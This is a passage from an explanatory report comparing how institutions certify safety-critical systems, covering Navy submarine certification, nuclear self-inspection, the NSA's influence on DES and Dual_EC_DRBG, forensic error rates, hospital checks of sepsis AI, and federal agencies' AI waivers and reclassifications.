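Three separate offices in the Navy's ship command take part in certifying a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, as the shuttle programme was. But a technical authority writes the requirements and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. The programme manager has to present the evidence with the other two in the room, and any of the three can stop the certification until somebody resolves the problem. All three offices belong to the Navy, unlike the Pentagon test office, which is outside the armed services, but the programme manager can't overrule the other two.

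The burden of proof also differs from NASA's. The Navy won't certify a submarine, however good the work, unless workers have signed records showing that they used the right materials and did the required tests. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must document the job and show that the system still meets the standard.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years after the programme began it lost one, the Scorpion, which had not been certified and sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the old rate it would have lost about 13.

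That gap is too large to be luck, but the programme doesn't explain all of it. The earlier losses include primitive boats from around the First World War, so better technology would probably have cut the rate anyway. The loss of the Scorpion isn't evidence for the programme either, since Sullivan says the programme would not have prevented it. Sullivan was also describing his own work, because his office had final authority over the programme's technical requirements.

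Sullivan was open about its problems, though. A review in the mid-1980s found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had created the separate safety office in 1985, partly to tighten compliance, and the loss of Challenger the next year made the review more urgent. In 2003 Sullivan was still worried that staff cuts would leave him short of engineers.

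The Navy's separate nuclear reactor programme divides power in a similar way. When the Columbia board studied it, the programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, which makes it harder to remove a director for causing delays.

### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives make up its board, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) would count both as threats to an auditor's independence, so one would have expected INPO to be a weak inspector.

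But the chief executives have good reason to want strict inspections of everyone else, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, describes this shared risk as one reason for INPO's founding. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, adds a financial reason. Nuclear liability law in effect makes plant owners insure each other, so they would all help pay for a serious accident at any one plant.

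INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who know how a plant works and where people cut corners. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO has the final say. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to numerical grades, blunt language and pressure from the rest of the industry. Chief executives can argue with a long report more easily than they can explain to their peers why their plant got a worse grade.

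The reports are confidential, which probably makes staff franker with inspectors but prevents the public from checking them. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained more authority after a review by senior executives.

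A plant's grade also affects its insurance premiums. One mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). A utility at odds with INPO therefore couldn't easily switch to an insurer that ignored INPO's grades.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since 1979. It also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore saves its members money, so its job is easier than that of an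 inspector whose advice only costs money.

The US nuclear industry has come close to an accident, however. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's operator was a member of INPO, the industry's own safety body, and the government had inspectors on site, but neither INPO nor the inspectors caught the damage before it became severe.

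Self-inspection works in large part because of the government regulator. INPO membership is voluntary, but a company that ignored INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC. When an oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, the commission's co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

That backing may now be weakening. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans such as reducing plant inspections. The NRC has also handed INPO some of its oversight of training, and the two bodies together wrote the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the official US account that other countries review. If the NRC relies on INPO and INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC, cutting back either one could also weaken the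 other.

New companies are a further test of self-regulation. Of nine firms in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many such firms have no working plant and haven't seen INPO save anybody money. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of these firms, said it was too early to commit. Insurers may change the firms' minds once there are reactors to insure.

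### How much do four cases prove?

Separate technical authority may be less effective than these cases suggest, because people chose the cases knowing how they had turned out. The Columbia board picked the Navy's programmes as models largely because they had avoided accidents. It didn't look for organisations that had a strong technical authority and failed anyway.

The RAF of the 1990s comes close to being an operator that kept its own systems safe. Haddon-Cave calls that period a high point for airworthiness, but by his own account the Nimrod's dangerous design dated from the 1960s onwards and its history of fuel leaks from the 1970s and 1980s. The RAF was still flying the same aircraft with the same hot pipes in the 1990s. Its formidable chief engineers might have found the hazard eventually, but they hadn't by the time the ministry abolished their post.

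The Navy's submarine programme had some of the same faults as NASA in the mid-1980s. If a certified submarine had sunk in 1985, investigators would probably have described a complacent organisation that no longer took its own standards seriously. The Navy deserves credit for catching the problem itself, but it may also have been lucky that no submarine sank first.

Outsiders had trouble telling good organisations from bad ones before the accidents. In 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel found that handing most shuttle operations to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. In 2004 and 2005 auditors praised the Nimrod team's safety management. Less dramatic cases may be more typical. The Department of National Defence's *Evaluation of the DND/CAF Airworthiness Programme* found that Canada's in-house military programme met the government's expectations but needed more independence.

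The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with no stake in cost or schedule, checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The Columbia board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets launched under this system and 14.6% for commercial ones. This comparison is better evidence than a single accident because it covers many launches, but the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

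The causation could also run the other way. An organisation that already cares about safety is more likely to give its engineers a veto, so another organisation could copy the veto and not get the same results. NASA, for example, had many safety offices that were weaker in practice than on paper.

Operators' own people were at risk in the failures as well as the successes. Astronauts died on Columbia and aircrew on the Nimrod. It may matter more whether the people making the decisions share the danger. Submarine designers and senior managers routinely go to sea on a new submarine's trials, whereas Haddon-Cave complained that decisions about the Nimrod had moved to people in "warm offices back home". Utility executives are not in the reactor building, but an accident at any plant could ruin their companies.

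Operators that kept their systems safe differed from those that did not in how they treated smaller failures. Major accidents were visible in both groups, since nobody can overlook a lost shuttle or a sunken submarine. But NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies, which hid how often foam came off. The Nimrod team did not track trends in fuel leaks. Nuclear plants, by contrast, can hardly ignore an emergency shutdown that costs $10 million.

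So the four cases can't show how much a separate technical authority reduces accidents. They do support the more modest claim that an organisation shouldn't let the people responsible for a deadline grant exceptions to its safety rules, since they have a reason to waive rules that would delay them. Both inquiries criticised combining these two jobs, and the Navy keeps them separate.

### Which of these conditions does an AI user body meet?

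The NSA's position under the June order looks more like the shuttle programme's than the submarine Navy's, because the order gives no other official the power to stop the director's decision. The agency may have an internal division of power that outsiders don't know about, and it could create one without a new law.

It does meet some of the conditions. Like SUBSAFE, the hacking benchmark has a narrow purpose, which makes clear requirements easier to write. NSPM-11's ban on unapproved material changes to certain military AI systems gives the agencies something like the Navy's control over work on a certified submarine, if they retest the model after each change. A hospital may have much less control when a vendor updates its sepsis alert.

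AI user bodies do worst on the visibility of failures, because a missed case of sepsis or a wrongly flagged message may never be discovered. The shuttle managers misread their warnings, but they at least had film of the foam coming off. Many AI users would first have to look for failures, for example by checking a random sample of cases where the system raised no alarm.

Most of the pressures behind INPO are also missing for organizations that use AI. The NSA has no insurer to raise its premiums and no group of similar agencies that would suffer for its mistakes. A hospital has insurers and regulators, but a bad sepsis alert in one hospital won't shut down the others. The companies that build AI models have more in common with nuclear utilities, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. Developers therefore have a reason to inspect each other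 that their customers lack.

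## What happened when spies and police shaped standards for their own tools?

The Navy's own sailors may die if it certifies a bad pipe joint on a submarine, but when a spy agency weakens encryption or a police laboratory overstates a fingerprint match, most of the harm falls on other people. The NSA has helped write American encryption standards since the 1970s, and crime laboratories long vouched for their own methods. Both had expertise that few outsiders could match.

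### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a way to encrypt the government's unclassified data. IBM eventually offered the only serious candidate, but the bureau couldn't judge it alone. NIST's paper *Data Encryption Standard* says that businesses and universities had little expertise in encryption at the time, so the bureau asked the NSA for help. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect in 1977, and companies began using it too.

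DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros). Each block goes through 16 rounds, and each round mixes in part of a secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Everything except the key is public. An attacker can look for a weakness in the tables or try every possible key, and the NSA influenced the defences against both.

The most important shortcut was differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then compares the results. The machine uses the same key for both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the inputs to each table. If some differences come out of the tables much more often than others, the attacker can trace a likely pattern of differences through the rounds of encryption and work back to the key.

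*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM's team, which included Coppersmith, had known about this method by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. Under one rule, a given change to a table's input could produce any particular change in its output at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced the pattern of changes through many tables, which made it very unlikely to survive all the rounds. The attack that outside researchers eventually published was impractical because it needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

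It isn't clear how much of this was the NSA's doing. Coppersmith says only that the agency gave IBM technical advice. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) says the NSA helped indirectly with the tables. Either way, the agency knew about the attack and approved a cipher that resisted it.

The NSA's influence on the key, by contrast, made the cipher easier to break. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), declassified documents show that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise cut that number by a factor of 256. A 48-bit key would have cut it by another factor of 256.

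In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that could find a DES key in about 4.5 days on average. It cost less than $250,000, according to the RFC Editor's *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)*. At the same speed, finding a 48-bit key would have taken about 25 minutes, and finding a 64-bit key about three years.

Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten writes that a 64-bit version would have been just as fast, so the shorter key did not save computing time, though shorter keys sometimes do. His contribution appears in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

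Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA from 1977, said in 1979 that the accusation that the agency had weakened DES was "totally false". He later told Stanford Magazine that the aim had been to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. That was a defensible compromise in the 1970s, when most thieves couldn't have afforded the computers needed to break it. Most scientists consulted by the Senate staff thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

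Richard George, who evaluated DES for the NSA, says in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the evaluators hadn't expected people to use it for so long and had made no provision for lengthening the key. He also says the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible, which is hard to reconcile with its request for a 48-bit key.

Outside experts suspected both the key and the tables, but they were right only about the key. They could count its bits and estimate the cost of an attack. At a 1976 workshop, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day. The experts couldn't assess the tables properly because IBM, which the NSA had asked to keep sensitive information from the tests private, wouldn't share all its design rules. Many people therefore suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor (a hidden weakness that only the NSA could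 exploit), although the tables were actually the strongest part of the design.

The secrecy had a real purpose, since publishing the rules would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. But the secrecy lasted about 18 years, according to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. The public could not learn that the tables were sound until Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack.

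### The random-number generator

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with a generator that stretches a small random input into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had contributed.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve where two points can be added to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, which is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step, the generator calculates sQ and outputs most of the bits of its horizontal coordinate. It then calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next value of s.

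Suppose whoever chose the points had picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could work out sQ from the generator's output and multiply it by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. From then on, they could predict everything the generator produced. Nobody else could detect the trick by looking at P and Q, because finding d means undoing the multiplication.

The NSA supplied the points P and Q. Members of the industry committee drafting a related standard, including NIST, learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005. In response, NIST added instructions for generating other points, but it still recommended the NSA's points and required them in products submitted for its certification.

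In 2006, researchers found that the generator's output was also slightly biased, like a weighted die. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more bits from each output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical by leaving the attacker too many missing bits to guess. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

NIST left the algorithm largely unchanged partly because the Defense Department was already using it. NIST also had no elliptic curve specialist on staff. One NIST employee later told the reviewers that the agency had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

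Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* recounts that Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible trapdoor at a conference in 2007. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm, and it withdrew the algorithm in April 2014.

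Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d, so the case is circumstantial. Felten considered a trapdoor "highly likely". Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC* that the algorithm was much slower and more biased than the alternatives, which leaves few ordinary reasons to promote it.

More than 50 certified products included the generator, though many may never have used it. Some versions of a widely used software library from the security company RSA ran it by default. A trapdoor can also help people other than its maker. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which sells firewalls, disclosed that someone had secretly altered its code. Researchers found that the change replaced Juniper's Q with another point, which would have let the intruders read traffic that customers thought was private.

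### What the review told NIST

NIST's director asked for an outside review, and seven experts each wrote a separate assessment. The NSA sent nobody to their main meeting. NIST also could not hand over its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA cleared it, so the organisation under suspicion controlled some of the evidence.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". It told NIST to hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly and run open competitions where appropriate. American law required NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee wanted NIST's managers to seek changes where that requirement hindered independent work. Felten went further and wanted outsiders to be able to conclude that the NSA had never had an opportunity to undermine a standard, so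 they would not have to guess its motives.

None of the reviewers' main recommendations required NIST to stop listening to the NSA, whose advice had led to some real improvements. The agency had found and fixed a weakness in an earlier NIST algorithm for creating digital fingerprints of files. It also contributed another of the four generators in the 2006 standard, and NIST kept that one. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) describes how the NSA quietly helped secure private communications from the 1990s onwards, even though this could make its own spying harder.

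In 2016, after two rounds of public comment, NIST adopted a new process for writing encryption standards. It had already told the reviewers that it would start identifying everything the NSA contributed or wrote. Knowing this helps outsiders decide where to look, but they still need the skill to find a problem.

The NSA had also supplied the starting values for elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. If it had secretly known of a weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million starting values until one produced a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did, but Felten advised NIST to generate new curves in public. In 2023 NIST approved additional curves from outside cryptographers and kept many of the old ones.

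NIST had used open competitions before the scandal. In 1997 it invited proposals from around the world for a replacement for DES. It received 15 eligible designs, and cryptographers spent several years attacking each other's entries. Two Belgians won, and their cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The NSA later approved this cipher, which outsiders had designed and tested in public, for top-secret information.

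Since 2016 NIST has used a similar process to choose encryption that should resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 proposals for the first round and published its first three standards in 2024. One candidate, SIKE, had been under scrutiny for nearly five years when two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer in 2022. An open process therefore doesn't guarantee that experts will find a flaw quickly, but in this case they found it before NIST made the design a standard.

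Competitions haven't ended the suspicion either. Daniel Bernstein, a critic of Dual_EC_DRBG, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's role in the quantum project. Competitions also work best when rivals can attack the same public design, so it would be harder to run one for a hacking benchmark whose questions have to stay secret.

### Crime laboratories and their error rates

Fingerprint and firearms examiners compare two patterns and decide whether they came from the same source. Many American crime laboratories belong to police forces, and for decades the examiners decided whether their own methods worked. In 1999, an FBI fingerprint expert testified in court that the method itself had an error rate of zero.

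In 2004 the FBI linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and jailed him for two weeks. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man. Several FBI examiners had confirmed the mistaken match, and so had an independent expert whom the court appointed for Mayfield. An outside review doesn't help much when the reviewer learned the same method and already knows the first examiner's answer.

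The National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009, at Congress's request. Its committee concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Other methods could be useful, for example to rule out a suspect, but nobody had properly measured how often most of them were wrong. The committee wanted Congress to create a national institute of forensic science outside the Justice Department. It also wanted public laboratories to be independent of police and prosecutors.

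In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside scientists, examined whether studies had established the accuracy of several forensic methods. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, gave most weight to tests in which the researchers knew the true source of each sample and the examiners did not. In an FBI study of fingerprints, examiners declared a false match in about 1 in 600 of the comparisons between different people's prints on which they reached a conclusion. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, the rate was 1 in 24, although many of those errors may have been clerical. The council accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but thought juries should hear that its false-match rate was substantial.

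Only one suitable study had tested firearms examiners, who match bullets and cartridge cases to guns. It found a false match in about 1 in 66 conclusive comparisons, while some earlier studies had suggested about 1 in 5,000. In those earlier studies, every bullet had a matching gun in the set, so examiners could answer by elimination. Police investigating a shooting often don't have the right gun, so the easier tests did little to measure the danger to an innocent gun owner.

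The error rate also depends on how researchers count "inconclusive" answers. In the better study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns. They declared 22 false matches and called 735 comparisons inconclusive. The error rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if researchers leave them out, and 35% if they count as errors. Counting them as errors is unfair to an examiner who is honestly unsure, but if they count as correct, an examiner can get a low error rate by avoiding every hard case.

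The council found bite-mark analysis far from valid, since examiners couldn't reliably agree on whether an injury was a bite. On hair comparison, it cited an FBI study that used DNA to check 80 pairs of hairs examiners had linked under a microscope and found that nine pairs came from different people. In 2015 the FBI had reported that its examiners gave flawed testimony in more than 90% of the first 268 trials it reviewed in which hair evidence helped the prosecution.

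### How prosecutors and examiners replied

The Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit. The National District Attorneys Association accused the council of bias and said it was unqualified. The FBI and firearms examiners objected that it had ignored many published studies.

Part of this criticism is fair. Examiners who volunteer for a study may differ from those who do real cases, and an average error rate doesn't show how good a particular laboratory is. Requiring more than one large study before accepting a method is also a judgement, and other scientists might set a different threshold. But many of the ignored studies had the same weakness as the easy firearms tests, and adding more of them wouldn't have fixed it. In 2017 the council said in an addendum that its critics had not identified studies that established the validity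 of the methods it had faulted.

The council's demands did produce better evidence. A later FBI-backed study of firearms examiners found false-match rates below 1% for bullets and cartridge cases, though critics still dispute how the study treats inconclusive answers. The examiners may have been right that their method was fairly accurate, but they had expressed confidence in it in court long before they had good measurements.

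### What replaced self-judgement?

Congress never created the national institute. The Justice Department and NIST set up a National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013, with scientists, judges and defence lawyers alongside practitioners, but the department let it expire in 2017. In 2014, NIST set up a network of committees that reviews and promotes technical standards. Many of its members work in crime laboratories, and most laboratories can choose whether to follow the standards.

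NIST has also reviewed the science behind particular methods, and in 2023 it found that bite-mark analysis lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. NIST doesn't investigate crimes, so it had less to lose from that finding than a police laboratory would. England and Wales went further in 2021 by giving their forensic science regulator legal powers.

Some American cities moved their crime laboratories out of their police departments, with mixed results. Houston did so in 2014, and its laboratory slips mock cases into examiners' normal work to check for mistakes. Washington, DC, made its laboratory independent in 2012, but the laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021 after a dispute over whether it had wrongly linked cartridge cases from two killings. Experts working for prosecutors, who use the laboratory's evidence, had caught an error that the laboratory defended.

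### Help and harm from the same expert

The NSA's work on DES shows most clearly how a user's mission can both strengthen and weaken a standard. Strong substitution tables served the agency's defensive mission by protecting American data from sophisticated attacks. But a long key would have obstructed its spying, and it pressed for a shorter one. A reviewer who asked only whether the NSA had improved DES could have truthfully answered yes and overlooked the shorter key.

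Police laboratories fit this pattern less well, because there is little sign that they set out to weaken a standard. They put much more effort into finding suspects, for example by building fingerprint databases, than into measuring how often they named the wrong person. They mostly failed to run tests that could have embarrassed them, which harmed defendants who had little money to hire their own experts.

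Outsiders noticed the shorter DES key at once, but took about 13 years to learn that the tables were sound. They warned publicly about Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year of its publication, but NIST waited six more years to act. Examiners testified about hair comparisons for decades before DNA testing exposed their errors. Outsiders needed data or design rules to tell good changes from bad ones, and sometimes it also took a scandal before anyone listened to them. The NSA's benchmark for AI hacking is classified, so outsiders can't yet see even its basic features, as they could with the DES key length.

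## How do hospitals, banks and civilian agencies check the AI they use?

Most civilian users of AI have less to keep secret than the NSA. A hospital, for example, can test a product on its own patient records and publish the result, and a few have done so. Hospitals, banks and civilian agencies all assess much of the AI they use themselves, but they differ in who can overrule them.

### What a hospital can find out

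Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.63. By that measure, the model's advantage over random guessing was at most half what Epic's own studies had reported.

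The gap came partly from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. These codes, which hospitals assign to get paid, are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The Michigan team had plenty of data and also knew which definition would matter on a ward.

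A single national test of the model would not have been enough. A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems. A cancer hospital that relied on the national average would probably overestimate how well the alert works for its own patients.

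Wong, Tuttle, Dutta and their colleagues did the newer checks of Epic's second version, mostly at large health systems with researchers on hand. Most hospitals in Chang and colleagues' survey said they evaluated their predictive AI after deployment, but such evaluations can be much less thorough than a study like Michigan's. Nobody appears to have counted how many hospitals could carry out such a study.

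Cost is an obstacle even for rich hospitals. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recalls in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. An executive at Signal1, which sells software for managing hospital AI, describes health systems going from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300. She has a commercial interest, but if her figures are even roughly right, few hospitals could afford to study every tool they use.

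### The plan for shared laboratories

CHAI is a non-profit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" that would test AI products before hospitals bought them. A small hospital could read a lab's report card instead of hiring its own data scientists. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* says CHAI also planned to put the report cards in a public registry.

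The planned location of the laboratories created a conflict of interest. According to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*, they would be at member institutions such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic. Large teaching hospitals build AI products as well as buy them, so a start-up might have to give its software to a potential competitor for testing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sell AI, were also involved in the coalition. Nuclear companies inspect each other's plants with some success, but they don't have this conflict because they don't sell each other reactors.

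The venture capital firm a16z argued that the scheme would let big companies control which products reached the market. The firm invests in start-ups, so it had a stake in the outcome, but its worry fits Stigler's argument that established firms can use regulation to keep out competitors. Republican members of Congress made a similar complaint in June 2024 and warned the FDA against handing its work to a group that gave small businesses no place in its governance.

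CHAI hadn't settled the basic questions either. It released draft rules for certifying laboratories in October 2024, but at a meeting that month members were still asking who the laboratories' main customers would be and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports. They also asked who would pay. A laboratory that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please developers, and one that belongs to a hospital may not want to fail a product the hospital already uses.

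The plan collapsed in early 2025, but CHAI didn't announce a change of direction until June. Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep. He says doctors and nurses turned out to care more about monitoring products after purchase than about testing them beforehand.

In one partnership that did start work, the company BeeKeeperAI tests heart-failure models on patient records from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* points out that this measures performance on nationally representative data but doesn't show how a model will perform on a particular hospital's patients. Given the nine-hospital study of Epic's model, that looks like a serious gap.

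CHAI then began to vet companies that help hospitals manage their AI. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. If CHAI recommends companies whose revenue it shares, it has a financial stake in their success. In February 2026, it asked these partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

By then the coalition had also lost the government's support. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, accused it in a newspaper article of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They wrote that they wouldn't make taxpayers fund a regulatory model that the government couldn't hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition. Anderson says that no health systems left and that several joined.

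Losing two large developers made CHAI more clearly a group of users, and Anderson now presents it as a voice for healthcare providers. This reduces the developers' conflict of interest, but the hospitals still have their own. O'Neill and Makary had a fair point about accountability, but in early 2026 hospitals still had no clear national rules to use instead.

CHAI's work with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, may matter more than the laboratories did. In September 2025 the two published guidance for hospitals with seven elements: formal oversight of AI, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, staff training, and voluntary, blinded reporting of safety problems. Hospitals still do the checking themselves. But if the Joint Commission made these elements a condition of accreditation, it could put pressure on hospitals in a way that CHAI can't.

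Other organisations are trying smaller versions of the original idea. The American Heart Association, for example, is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease. The association has less at stake in a particular product than a hospital that has bought it.

### Agencies that can excuse themselves

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets national rules for AI use by US civilian agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced similar rules from the Biden administration. M-25-21's safeguards don't bind spy agencies, and it excludes national security systems, which NSPM-11 covers.

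The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and keep humans in charge. The agency must also let affected people give feedback and, where appropriate, appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

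The agency that wants the system does all this itself. An independent reviewer must examine the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer can comment, and then another official signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give this second role to someone accountable for the mission outcome. That person has good reason to care whether the system works, but accident investigators criticised NASA and the Nimrod team for a very similar combination of jobs.

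Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the safeguards for a particular system. The officer has to conclude in writing that following the safeguard would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days, but doesn't need OMB's approval. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

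### Why there are so few waivers

AI officers have granted very few waivers, unlike the shuttle programme, which granted thousands. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the April deadline and examined their public inventories of AI systems. It found that most didn't mention waivers. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

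An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a system isn't high-impact. OMB lists uses that it presumes are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and detecting fraud in government services. An official can reject the presumption by sending the agency's AI officer a written explanation, which OMB sees only if it asks.

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. They classified 445 as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to GovExec (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts another 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four they kept in the category. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives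 instructions only for summaries of waivers.

Some of these decisions are probably right. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant may well not decide anything about anyone's rights. Other decisions are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory with its July update, which was three months late. The border agency had downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identity without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier description of the safeguards.

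Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a different exemption, which frees small, short pilots from most of the safeguards. It moved a tool for analysing licence plates back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress".

Much of the disagreement is over the phrase "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventories, thinks the definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all, which is much easier to establish. British police say that trained staff check every face match, and an American agency with similar checks could argue that its AI wasn't the principal basis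 for any decision. OMB partly anticipated this argument by saying that AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran a pilot project that used AI to find fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the project wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general disagreed. The SBA had also left the pilot out of its inventory of AI uses.

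Agencies can also get help reaching the answer they want. In August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that some AI used to help evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

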